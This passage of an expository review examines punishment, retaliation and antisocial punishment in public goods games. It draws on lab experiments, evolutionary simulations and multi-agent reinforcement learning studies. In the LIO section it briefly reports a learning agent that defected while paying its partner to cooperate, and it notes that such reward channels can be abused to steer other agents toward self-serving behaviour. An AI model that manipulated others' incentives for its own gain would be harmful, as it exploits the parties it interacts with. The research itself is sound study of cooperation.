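The version with the lowest contributions closely resembles Nikiforakis's design, and it again reduced cooperation, although the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.08). Contributions were highest, at 18.3 tokens, when players could see who had punished whom in the current and earlier rounds. This was significantly higher than the 14.0 tokens with anonymous punishment (*p* = 0.014). The other four versions did not differ significantly from their anonymous counterparts. With six comparisons, a *p*-value of 0.014 is weaker evidence than it would be alone, and a standard correction would multiply it by six, to 0.084.

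Players in the most successful version still retaliated, but they seem to have chosen their targets better. They retaliated against only 5.6 percent of punishments from someone who had contributed more than they had. They were 7.6 times as likely to retaliate against antisocial punishment, compared with 1.8 times in the least successful version. These ratios rest on few cases, and the differences between versions are not statistically significant. Players rarely punished anyone for how they had treated a third person, so enforcement by bystanders can't explain the result. Kamei and Putterman conjecture that players learned whom the group thought it right to punish by seeing the whole pattern of punishment.

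Some players also avoided retaliation. When they could see who had punished whom but had no record of past rounds, they punished mostly in the second stage, because nobody could trace it afterwards. Nikiforakis's design ruled this out by letting only the targets of punishment act in the final stage.

Andrighetto and colleagues report a different kind of contrary evidence. They had 192 students in Valencia play ten rounds without punishment, ten with punishment and counter-punishment, and ten more without either. In the middle ten rounds, groups that could not communicate contributed 10.0 tokens, which is not significantly different from the 10.7 that groups with a single punishment stage had contributed in an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

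Three other conditions let players communicate during the middle rounds. In the first, players could attach a message to their punishment saying how much one should contribute and giving one of three reasons. In the second, anyone who counter-punished had to write something to the target. The third combined the two. Contributions averaged 15.0, 15.4 and 14.1 tokens, all significantly higher than without messages. Earnings were also higher in the last five of these rounds, though only weakly so in the combined condition. In the earlier experiment, groups with one punishment stage and messages about contributions had averaged 14.5 tokens, so messages made a large difference with or without a counter-punishment stage.

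Retaliation may still be harmful. Players in Valencia kept the same numbers and learned who had punished them. If the same was true of the earlier experiment, players there could also retaliate in the next round, even though it had only one punishment stage. There was also little cooperation for a counter-punishment stage to destroy. The groups without messages had contributed 8.4 tokens before punishment became available, and their increase to 10.0 was not significant.

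The messages may have worked mainly by settling how much everyone should contribute. Players asked for 15 to 16 tokens on average, and contributions came close to that. In over 70 percent of the messages sent with punishment, players gave the reason that everyone would be better off, while at most a tenth of the messages contained a threat. Messages sent with counter-punishment were often friendly, and many were simply requests for a larger contribution. Some evidence suggests that players counter-punished less when they could communicate, but they punished just as much.

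### Which differences in design matter?

The next table compares the main designs. The last column gives the effect on contributions compared with a single punishment stage.

| | Rounds with punishment | Player numbers | Punishments shown | Possible targets in later stages | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikiforakis | 10 | New every round | One's own | One's punishers | Lower |
| Denant-Boemont and colleagues, revenge condition | 20 | New every round | One's own | Anyone | Lower |
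| Denant-Boemont and colleagues, five stages | 20 | New every round | All | Anyone | Lower |
| Kamei and Putterman, least successful | 15 | New every round | One's own | One's punishers | Lower (weak evidence) |
| Kamei and Putterman, most successful | 15 | Fixed | All, with past rounds | Anyone | Higher |
| Engelmann and Nikiforakis | 30 | Fixed | All | Anyone, repeatedly | Not significant |
| Andrighetto and colleagues, no messages | 10 | Fixed | One's own | Anyone | Not significant |

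The number of rounds doesn't explain the split, since retaliation lowered contributions over both 10 and 20 rounds. Fixed player numbers look more promising, because every design with lower contributions gave players new numbers each round. But Kamei and Putterman's other two versions with retaliation and new numbers showed no significant harm, and in the earlier experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann, fixed numbers made people less willing to punish free riders. Limiting retaliation to one's own punishers can't be decisive either, since players in Rennes could punish anyone in the second stage and revenge still lowered contributions.

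Full information is not enough by itself. In Rennes, adding a second stage, in which players saw every punishment, lowered contributions. At Brown, it made no significant difference unless players also saw a record of past rounds.

That record is the best-supported explanation. Kamei and Putterman tested two versions of the game with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Where players saw all punishments, the record raised contributions from 14.9 to 18.3 tokens (*p* = 0.034). Where they saw only who had punished them, contributions rose from 10.3 to 13.7, which was not a significant increase, but earnings rose significantly (*p* = 0.048). The other experiments in the table do not appear to have given players such a record. Even in Melbourne, where players kept the same numbers and could follow each other over time, they had to rely on memory.

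Kamei and Putterman also suggest that people calm down when they must contribute again before they can retaliate. When players knew only who had punished them, contributions were 16.5 tokens without a second stage and 10.3 with one (*p* = 0.005). But the version without a second stage also reminded players of the previous round. When both versions showed past behaviour, the gap narrowed (16.5 against 13.7) and was no longer significant. With full information and a record, groups with the second stage did slightly better than groups without it. One extra stage may be harmless under the right conditions, but the losses in Rennes and the feuds in Melbourne suggest that a long series of stages does harm.

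### Anger and aim

In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) examined why people retaliate. At the University of York, 336 students played either as individuals or in teams of three. Before each decision, team members chatted for a minute and each proposed a number, and the median became the team's decision. Neither individuals nor teams contributed or earned significantly more when they could punish and counter-punish than when they could do neither. The experiment had no condition with punishment alone, so it can't show how much retaliation reduced the benefit of punishment.

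Most punishment in York fell on people who had contributed less than their group's average. Yet players who punished these low contributors lost about as much to retaliation as players who punished anyone else (1.9 and 2.6 points on average, not a significant difference). York players therefore did little to target their retaliation at those who had punished cooperators, unlike players in the most successful groups at Brown.

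Two coders classified the teams' conversations by motive. The only motive that reliably predicted counter-punishment was emotional, such as anger at the team that had punished them. Kamei and Tabero's conclusion that emotion alone drives counter-punishment is too strong, because they excluded motives on which the coders agreed too little, and Nikiforakis found that counter-punishment was partly strategic. *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment* reports that people also hit back when they think the punisher had bad motives. If so, records and messages might reduce counter-punishment by making punishment look deserved.

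Another remedy keeps the second stage but hides the information players need for revenge. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, players learned how much others had punished high, average and low contributors, but not whom they had punished. Kamei and Putterman report that players then punished those who had targeted above-average contributors about three times as heavily as those who had targeted below-average ones. As a result, players punished high contributors less. But they also punished low contributors slightly less, and the small gains in contributions and earnings were not significant.

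### Handing punishment to an authority

The oldest proposed remedy is to have an authority punish offenders instead of leaving it to individuals. Kamei and Putterman trace it to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who argued that people willingly give the state their right to punish because offenders' resistance makes punishing dangerous. Engelmann and Nikiforakis likewise suggest that the harm feuds do may explain why groups let the police, a senior partner or the head of a family do the punishing, but they did not test this.

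Somebody has to pay for an authority, and it addresses both losses only if offenders can't retaliate against it. Appointing an outsider doesn't prevent retaliation. In the game by Balafoutas and colleagues, the onlookers had lost nothing to the taker, but takers still struck back at them, and the threat put onlookers off punishing.

Kamei and Putterman cite two experiments on the choice between formal and peer sanctions, and suggest that retaliation, if serious and common, could explain why modern societies try to suppress peer punishment. Their own results imply that the value of an authority depends on how well peers do without one. Suppose an authority gets everyone to contribute fully, so that each player earns 32 tokens a round before paying for it. Players with open-ended punishment in Melbourne earned 24.3 tokens in the later rounds, so they would gain from an authority that cost them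 less than 7.7 tokens each per round. Players with full information and a record at Brown earned 29.5, so they would gain only if it cost less than 2.5.

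## When does it pay to punish a cooperator?

People may punish cooperators out of anger, envy or resentment, but a program need not have any of these emotions. In a repeated game, an agent that cares only about its own payoff might punish cooperators to stop them from punishing free riders. Otherwise it seems to have no reason to punish them, because punishing costs a token and a player who already contributes everything cannot respond by contributing more. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more than others become more common, so punishing can help a strategy spread by improving the player's relative position, even while it lowers the player's own payoff.

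### Relative payoffs

Suppose that a player in a group of *N* buys one punishment point at the one-for-three rate. The punisher gains two tokens relative to the target but loses one relative to everybody else. The average payoff of the other *N* − 1 players falls by 3/(*N* − 1). Relative to that average, the punisher's position changes by

3/(*N* − 1) − 1

| Group size | Relative to the target | Relative to each bystander | Relative to the others' average |
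|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | – | +2 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 10 | +2 | −1 | −0.67 |

In the standard group of four, punishing does not increase the punisher's lead over the others' average earnings. If one player free rides and three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 tokens and the contributors earn 24 each, a lead of 20. If the free rider then spends one token to reduce one contributor's earnings by three, the free rider has 43 and the others have 21, 24 and 24. Their average is 23, so the lead is still 20.

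If people copy those who have higher payoffs, a strategy can spread even if it lowers its users' payoffs, as long as it lowers their competitors' payoffs more. A lone punisher in a large population will rarely benefit from this, because it can hurt only a few competitors and falls behind the rest.

Punishment is much more effective when many players use it against a few. Suppose three members of a group of four share a strategy, and each buys one punishment point against a newcomer with a different strategy. Each punisher loses one token and the newcomer loses nine, so the punishers gain eight tokens relative to the newcomer. If the newcomer instead buys one point against each of the other three, all four players lose three tokens, so their relative standing doesn't change. Punishment can therefore protect a common strategy from a rare one, and it works just as well when the common strategy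 is free riding.

### Punishers who stay out of the game

Earlier models missed this possibility because they allowed only cooperators to punish. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) used such a model and found that costly punishment can become established if players may opt out of the public goods game. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) kept the option to leave but let everyone punish anyone.

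In Rand and Nowak's model, randomly drawn groups play a single game. Each player contributes, free rides or opts out. Players who opt out, called loners, receive a fixed payoff, which is more than players earn when everyone free rides and less than they earn when everyone contributes. All players, including loners, can then pay to punish others in their group. A strategy combines one of the three actions with a yes-or-no rule for punishing each of the three types of player, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak call punishment antisocial only when its target is a cooperator, so punishment between free riders does not count.

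After each round, one randomly chosen player changes strategy. The player usually copies someone else, choosing whom to copy with probability proportional to *e*^π, where π is that person's payoff. Occasionally, the player picks a strategy at random. In the main calculations, these random choices are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before another appears.

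Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run share of each type of player and averaged it over 100,000 random combinations of payoffs:

| | Cooperators | Free riders | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 33.7% | 18.4% | 47.9% |
| Only cooperators punish, and only free riders | 86.8% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| All 24 strategies | 33.6% | 29.6% | 36.8% |

With all 24 strategies available, punishment no longer increased cooperation. Cooperators made up less than half the population in over 98 percent of the payoff combinations.

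One of Rand and Nowak's examples shows why. In groups of five, each contributor puts 1 into a pot, which is tripled and shared among those who take part. Loners stay out and receive 1. Without punishment, the population cycles from cooperators to free riders to loners and back. Free riders displace cooperators because they share the pot without contributing. Once everyone free rides, they all earn 0, so loners do better with 1. Among loners, two cooperators who land in the same group earn 2 each, so cooperation returns.

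When loners punish cooperators, each loner gives up 0.3 for every cooperator it punishes, and that cooperator loses 1. A single cooperator in a group with four such loners has nobody to play with, so it receives the loner's payoff of 1, loses 4 to punishment and ends with −3. In a population of 100 with only one cooperator, the loners earn 0.99 on average, so the next player who switches strategy is about 54 times as likely to copy any given loner as to copy the cooperator. Two cooperators in the same group would still do worse than its loners, with −1 each against 0.4. Cooperators therefore cannot easily return, and loners dominate the population for longer.

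Free riders can protect themselves from loners in the same way, and cooperators can protect themselves from free riders. When only cooperators could punish, the cycle stopped at cooperation, but when everyone can, it may stop at any of the three strategies. On average, 40 percent of players had a strategy that punished cooperators, 41 percent had one that punished free riders and 37 percent had one that punished loners. About four fifths of the players who punished cooperators were loners, while free riders mostly punished loners.

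Everyone would earn more if all players gave up punishment, but any group that gave it up alone would lose its protection. Cooperation was above 65 percent only when punishment was almost harmless, taking away 0.11 on average (a contribution costs 1). Across all the payoff combinations, punishment took away 7.45 on average. That is far more than in the 16-city experiment, where one player could take away at most 30 tokens from another, or 1.5 times a full contribution. This severity doesn't seem to drive the main result, though, because the example above, where punishment takes away exactly one contribution, gave a very similar outcome.

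The result depends more on letting loners punish. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that it may seem strange for loners to avoid the game and then seek out cooperators to punish. García and Traulsen (2012) found that selection favours cooperation again if free riders can punish cooperators but loners cannot.

The model also fits human experiments only indirectly, because players in those experiments cannot opt out. When Rand and Nowak removed that option from their model, free riders who punish cooperators were always the most common type, unlike in experiments in Boston or Zurich. They suggest that people in the laboratory follow habits that evolved where opting out was possible.

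To test this, Rand and Nowak recruited 196 people online for two games, the first optional and the second compulsory with punishment. A quarter opted out of the first game for a fixed 50 cents. In the second, these people spent significantly more than the others on punishing full contributors, but not significantly more on punishing people who gave nothing. This agrees with the prediction, but it would also be expected if distrustful people both avoid group projects and resent those who contribute to them. Rand and Nowak accept that other explanations are possible.

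### Free riders as a shield

In Rand and Nowak's model anyone can meet anyone. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, placed players on a square grid, where each interacts only with nearby players, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They allowed four strategies:

- plain cooperators, who contribute and never punish
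- plain free riders, who do neither
- prosocial punishers, who contribute and punish both kinds of free rider
- antisocial punishers, who free ride and punish both kinds of cooperator

Every player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A contribution costs 1, and the group's contributions are multiplied by *r* and shared equally. Both kinds of punishment have the same cost and the same effect. To update strategies, the simulation picks a random player and one of its neighbours at random. The player copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly with the neighbour's advantage in total payoff, so players usually copy more successful neighbours but sometimes copy less successful ones.

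In a fully mixed population, cooperators would win only if *r* exceeded the group size of five. On a grid, they can survive at a lower *r* because they form clusters. Perc and colleagues explain that cooperators inside a cluster are surrounded by other cooperators, so free riders cannot exploit them. At *r* = 3.8, clustering alone sustained cooperation, and antisocial punishers survived only under a narrow range of conditions.

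At *r* = 3, cooperators could not survive by clustering alone and needed punishment. When Szolnoki and Perc included only prosocial and antisocial punishers, cooperation died out no matter how much punishment reduced the payoff of the punisher or the punished. Both sides punish each other, but each prosocial punisher also contributes 1 and gets back only 3/5 of it.

Adding the two non-punishing strategies reversed the result in a sizable part of the range. Plain free riders and antisocial punishers earn the same when there are no cooperators nearby. Near cooperators, antisocial punishers give up some of their payoff to punish, so plain free riders earn more and replace them. Prosocial punishers in turn replace the plain free riders, whom they punish without being punished back. A cluster of prosocial punishers surrounded by a thin layer of plain free riders therefore expands, as the layer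 moves outwards and displaces the antisocial punishers. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the prosocial punishers replace the remaining free riders too.

Second-order free riding, which usually undermines the punishment of free riders, here undermines the punishment of cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc checked the mechanism by starting a simulation with two clusters of prosocial punishers surrounded by antisocial ones. The small cluster, which had a protective layer, grew until it filled the grid, while the large one, which had none, shrank.

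Plain free riders protect cooperation from antisocial punishers only if punishing costs enough. When the cost is low, free riders save little by not punishing, so they displace antisocial punishers too slowly. The three strategies may then keep replacing one another across the grid indefinitely, or the antisocial punishers may win. If punishing costs too much for the harm it does, free riding wins. The need for a high enough cost is in tension with Egas and Riedl's experiment, where cooperation lasted only when punishment was low-cost and effective. Low-cost punishment helps whoever uses it, and in the model, punishing costs antisocial punishers the same as everyone else.

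The simulations also needed very large populations. One that ended with prosocial punishers everywhere used a grid of 640,000 players, and the punishers nearly died out before a small cluster of them happened to form among plain free riders. Szolnoki and Perc treat failures on smaller grids as artefacts, because a strategy that can spread will eventually do so in a large enough population if it gets started somewhere. That is reasonable when the aim is to find out which strategies are stable, but it is less reassuring for a village or a few hundred programs, where such a cluster may never form.

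The two models reach different conclusions partly because they differ in who interacts with whom. A protective layer can form only where players have lasting neighbours, and Szolnoki and Perc stress that the effect disappears in a well-mixed population. But their model also has no loners, who do most of the antisocial punishment in Rand and Nowak's. We would need a grid model with punishing loners to tell how much of the difference comes from space. Space may not be essential for punishment to evolve. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) describes a model in which punishers draw on a shared pool of resources, and punishment of free riders evolves and promotes cooperation without any of the usual mechanisms.

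### Penalties on enforcers

In both models, other players punish cooperators. An authority can also punish them, perhaps to prevent feuds, by penalising people who do their own enforcement. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could go wrong.

The players play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. There are four strategies: plain cooperators, defectors, punishers who cooperate and pay to penalise defectors, and rewarders who cooperate and pay to reward other cooperators. The simulations place 10,000 players on a grid, where they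 copy neighbours much as in Szolnoki and Perc's model. An outside institution can deduct 1 from the payoffs of any strategies it chooses.

Cooperation was highest when the institution penalised only defectors, and lower when it penalised punishers as well. When it penalised only punishers, or only punishers and rewarders, cooperation fell almost to zero, below its level with no institution.

Without the institution, punishers earn less than plain cooperators only when they meet defectors, so the two earn almost the same where defectors are rare. The institution penalizes punishers whoever they meet, so plain cooperators displace them even where everyone cooperates. Defectors can then exploit the plain cooperators.

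This finding matters only where peer enforcement was already working. Punishing or rewarding cost a player 0.6 in payoff, and cooperation died out under every policy when these actions changed the other player's payoff by 0.4 or 1. The policies produced different results only when the effect was 3, five times the cost. Even then, the share of players who cooperated fell from three quarters to less than a quarter under the best policy. The model also has no feuds and no defectors who punish, so it includes the main harm of suppressing peer punishment but not the main benefit.

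*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) considers penalties imposed by the public. Its three strategies are defending democratic institutions, disrupting them, and sparing disruptors while penalising defenders for confronting them. Topaz compares the third group, the non-punishing public, to Rand and Nowak's punishing loners. The model uses replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share of an infinitely large population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

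Topaz assumes that defenders beat disruptors when only those two are present, and that the public beats defenders. If disruptors also beat the public, the three strategies replace each other in a cycle. Depending on the payoffs, they either settle into a stable mixture or go through ever longer periods in which almost everyone uses one strategy. Disruption survives in both cases, although defenders would eliminate it if the public were absent.

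The alternative is that the public and disruptors can each spread among the other. Defenders then disappear if the public's growth rate when it is rare among disruptors reaches

*b* / (1 + *a*/*c*)

where *b* is the growth rate of rare defenders among disruptors, *a* is the rate at which rare defenders decline among the public, and *c* is the growth rate of rare disruptors among the public. If *a* and *c* are equal, the threshold is half of *b*. The public can thus drive out defenders even when its own advantage among disruptors is only half as large as theirs.

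This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the people who excuse disruptors are the same people who penalise defenders, which Topaz says nobody has tested directly. The second is that defenders do worse than the public when there are no disruptors to confront. A penalty that applies only when defenders confront somebody would not be enough, so the model must include a constant burden, such as time spent on vigilance or a lasting reputation for being quarrelsome.

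The endless return of disruption also depends on assuming an infinite population, in which a strategy can become extremely rare without vanishing. Topaz simulated finite populations with one set of payoffs that produces the lengthening cycle. When 1,000 people only copied each other, the public was usually the first strategy to disappear, and defenders took over completely in 73 percent of runs. With 100,000 people, they took over in 89 percent. Disruption kept returning only when people sometimes adopted a strategy at random, which let lost strategies reappear. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors then held a majority between 19 and 45 percent of the time.

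### Copying and learning

In all these models, punishment of cooperators can persist without any emotion behind it. How often it persists depends heavily on which strategies the modeller includes. Cooperation fell from 87 to 34 percent when Rand and Nowak went from four strategies to 24, and Szolnoki and Perc's result reversed when they went from two to four. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, also started from all possible strategies in their game. They found that players can come to coordinate their punishment of free riders, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how stable this coordination is.

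Even 24 strategies cover only a small part of what people do. The punishment rules in these models are fixed and depend only on what the target is doing now. A player cannot punish a small shortfall less than a large one, retaliate against a particular punisher or consult a record of who punished whom. The models therefore leave out feuds, as well as the record that did most to protect cooperation in the Brown experiments.

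The players also don't learn from their own experience. They change by copying someone else or by switching at random, which is why hurting a competitor can benefit a player. A learning agent normally compares the rewards of its own actions. Such an agent loses a token for each punishment point it assigns, and the three tokens its target loses don't benefit it unless they change what the target does later or the agent's reward depends on other agents' payoffs, as inequity-averse rewards do. Relative payoffs would matter again if developers trained many agents and kept only those that outscored the rest.

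Copying and learning are not completely distinct. Topaz points out that replicator dynamics can also describe a single individual who repeats whatever has worked, provided that the individual plays often and adjusts only slightly each time. The population shares then become that individual's probabilities of choosing each strategy. A very simple learner could therefore follow the same equations, but the equations do not describe an agent that remembers earlier rounds and punishes differently depending on whom it faces.

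## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to punish the right targets?

Punishment benefits a selfish learning agent only if it changes the target's later behavior. Suppose a player in the standard public goods game spends four tokens on punishing a free rider, who then starts contributing all 20 tokens. The punisher gets back 8 tokens in every round that the target keeps contributing. An agent that could foresee this would punish free riders and leave full contributors alone, but the link between punishment and later contributions is hard to discover through reinforcement learning.

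### Deterrence comes after the episode has ended

Agents usually train in episodes. They play a fixed number of rounds, adjust their policies and start again, and each agent judges an action by the rewards that follow it in the same episode. The punisher loses four tokens immediately, but the free rider it punishes changes only when it adjusts its own policy, usually in small steps over many episodes. By the time the free rider contributes more, the episodes in which it was punished are over. The punisher's rewards in those episodes reflect only the loss, so it learns to stop punishing.

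A target could respond sooner if its policy already made it contribute more after a punishment. But it would first have to learn that response from agents that punish consistently. Untrained agents choose almost at random, so they punish contributors about as often as free riders. Under the four-point condition, such punishment gives nobody a reason to contribute, however heavy it is. Targets therefore can't learn to contribute until punishers aim at free riders, which punishers can't learn to do until targets respond.

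Rewards that agents give each other have the same problem. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a two-player game called Escape Room, in which one player must pull a lever before the other can leave through a door and collect 10 points. The player who pulls the lever loses 1 point and gains nothing, so ordinary learners never solved the game. Some agents had an extra action that let them give points to the other player. They could have earned more by rewarding their partner for pulling the lever, but they learned to do this in only some of 20 training runs.

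### Learning through the other agent's update

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an incentive function as well as an ordinary policy. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and produces a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive each other's payments.
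2. Each recipient adjusts its policy to raise its total reward, including the payments.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each sender adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

For the fourth step, the sender has to know how a slightly different payment would have changed the second episode. It uses the chain rule of calculus:

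effect of the payment on the sender's reward = effect of the payment on the recipient's new policy × effect of that policy on the sender's reward

The recipient's update formula includes the payment, so the sender can find the first factor by differentiating the formula with respect to the payment. The sender estimates the second factor from the second episode. LIO therefore credits a payment with a benefit that ordinary reinforcement learning misses because the benefit arrives one episode later.

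LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward in Escape Room, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three players when two must pull the lever. They also did well in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

The first factor is only as accurate as the sender's model of the recipient. If the recipient learns more slowly than the model predicts, the sender overestimates what a payment will achieve. If the recipient doesn't learn at all, the payment achieves nothing. If the model gets the direction of the recipient's response wrong, the sender rewards the wrong action. These points follow from the formula, not from experiments. The closest test used a version of LIO in which the sender estimates the recipient's policy from its behaviour. This version also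 solved both Escape Room games, but learned more slowly. Even here, the sender had access to the recipient's observations, rewards and type of learning rule.

A targeting error also appeared in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues tested the apple collector's incentive function at several points in training, using partners with scripted behaviour. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the function gave significantly larger rewards for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. The agent's training partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the agent may have unlearned the distinction.

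LIO agents cannot punish cooperators, because the rewards they give are never negative, but they can still use those rewards to serve their own interests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a LIO agent defected while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating. Their combined payoff was close to −3, compared with about −2 when two LIO agents played each other and both cooperated. A self-interested agent can abuse any learned channel that lets it change another agent's reward, by encouraging whatever behaviour benefits it. If the channel also carried penalties, the agent could punish cooperation that didn't suit it.

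Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such abuse. Recipients in LIO cannot refuse a payment. According to *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), earlier methods generally feed peer rewards and penalties directly into the recipient's learning, without giving the recipient a chance to respond.

### Paying agents to punish defectors

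A simpler way around the delay is to reward punishers immediately. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023; journal version 2025) took this approach in a detailed study of whom trained agents punish, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, with 20 runs per condition. With direct punishment, the two partners decided after each round whether to punish each other. With third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each decided whether to punish one of the partners. Some populations had both.

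In half of the conditions, agents met at random, and in the other half each agent chose its partner for the episode by reputation. The chosen partner couldn't refuse, so popular agents played more often. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1.

Dasgupta and Musolesi call punishment just if the target defected and unjust if the target cooperated, whatever the punisher did. The usual definition of antisocial punishment would also include one defector punishing another. Just punishment raised the punisher's reputation by 2, and unjust punishment lowered it by 3.

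Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, a far worse ratio for punishers than the one-for-three exchange. But an agent that punished a defector also received a bonus. With a bonus of 7, punishing a defector still meant a net loss of 3, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. With a bonus of 12, punishing a defector brought a net gain of 2, and cooperation emerged in every condition. All the results below come from populations with the larger bonus.

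These agents could see both players' moves before punishing, and their own reward showed immediately whether they had picked the right target, so they did not have to discover deterrence. They still had to learn to use this information, because an agent that punished regardless of its target's behaviour would gain on balance only if more than five sixths of its targets were defectors.

In the early episodes, populations with direct punishment punished more than any other population and often targeted cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. After about episode 140, they began to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward. Cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350. As defectors became rarer, punishment declined, and by episode 475 it was lower than in any other condition.

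| | Cooperation at the end | Unjust punishment at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct punishment | Lowest | None reported | Highest |
| Third-party punishment | Higher | Some | Intermediate |
| Both | Highest | Some | Lowest |

With direct punishment and partner selection, about 10 percent of agents still defected at the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi give no percentage for the unjust punishment that remained in the other conditions, but it clearly lowered total reward. An unjust punishment reduces the two agents' combined reward by 13 units, 10 for the punisher and 3 for the target, while a just one reduces it by 1 unit after the bonus. Populations with both direct and third-party punishment had twice as many opportunities to punish cooperators, so they earned the least reward despite cooperating the most.

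The agents reportedly never punished unjustly in the direct condition, which is hard to reconcile with how they trained. To keep exploring, they made at least 20 percent of their punishment decisions at random, and half of those would be decisions to punish, so they would punish about a tenth of cooperators by chance. With 10 percent defectors, about half of all punishment would then be unjust. The reported result makes sense only if it describes what the agents had learned to prefer and leaves out their random choices.

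Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that with third-party punishment, cooperation spread so quickly that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. This could explain why the agents failed to punish defectors, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why they punished cooperators, since they had many chances to learn that doing so reduced their reward by 10.

Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. Suppose that agents punish every defector and, by mistake, 5 percent of cooperators. If half of the agents defect, 95 percent of punishments hit defectors. That share falls to 69 percent if a tenth of agents defect and to 29 percent if one in fifty does. It can therefore fall because more agents cooperate, even if agents choose their targets as accurately as before.

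When agents could choose their partners, they learned to pick cooperators almost every time, but they did not prefer punishers to non-punishers. With direct punishment, they did learn to favour agents that punished justly, and partner selection also smoothed out small cycles of defection and punishment. With third-party punishment, partner selection slightly slowed learning.

Reputations became harmful when agents could see them while deciding whether to punish, and defection spread whichever kind of punishment they used. Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that punishment works better when it responds to what an agent has just done than to its past. The record that helped cooperation in the Brown experiments showed who had punished whom, whereas a reputation here was a single number that combined an agent's moves with its punishments.

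More practice at enforcement may also improve targeting. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an experiment by Köster and colleagues in which 12 agents collected berries and could punish each other. Adding a "silly rule", one that benefited nobody, reduced unjust punishment. Their explanation is that such rules make a group's norms easier to learn. But the berry game did not put individual and group interests in conflict, so it cannot show whether silly rules help sustain cooperation.

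In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations, the designers decided how each action affected an agent's reputation. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), agents instead learned reputations from their own interactions, without predefined norms. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) placed one agent that learns to assess reputations in a network of ten, among agents that would otherwise have settled on defection. The learning agent led the others to cooperate with it and with each other. With these methods, designers don't have to define good behaviour, but the results concern cooperation, not whether agents punish the right targets.

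### When the rules choose the target

Many studies rule out unjust punishment by allowing agents to punish only defectors. Some also restrict who can punish. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), only cooperators can punish, and they do so with a set probability.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, do without punishers altogether. Their agents play the same grid game as in Szolnoki and Perc's model, with 40,000 players. A formula deducts a penalty from every defector's reward, equal to 0.5 for each of its four neighbours that cooperates, while cooperators pay nothing. Contributing to all five of a player's groups costs 5 and returns *r*, the multiplier on contributions. For a player with *n* cooperating neighbours, contributing therefore pays immediately if

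*r* + 0.5*n* > 5

*r* has to exceed 3 when there are four cooperating neighbours and 5 when there are none, which is the same threshold as without a penalty. The method therefore gives defectors a strong incentive to cooperate at the edge of a cooperative cluster, but none where all their neighbours defect.

Penalties from an authority that can identify every defector without using any resources are closer to a tax than to peer punishment. Experiments with such penalties show how agents respond to perfectly aimed punishment, but not whether agents would choose the right targets themselves. The choice of targets matters because in Rand and Nowak's model, punishment no longer increased cooperation once anyone could punish anyone.

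### Learning what counts as defection

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) neither tell agents who has defected nor reward them for punishing. Their experiments show how such rewards can go wrong. In the Coin Game, each of two agents gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is of its colour. With one method that rewards agents for punishing, both ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

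Agents also failed when left to learn punishment by ordinary means. A standard learner with an added punishing action kept taking its partner's coins. Agents with a separate punishment network that Tang and colleagues trained to maximise the group's total reward did the same, so selfishness was not the only obstacle.

Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC) has two parts. The first is a network that learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's own reward. It gives more harmful actions higher probabilities, and an extra term in its training discourages it from putting all the probability on one action. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

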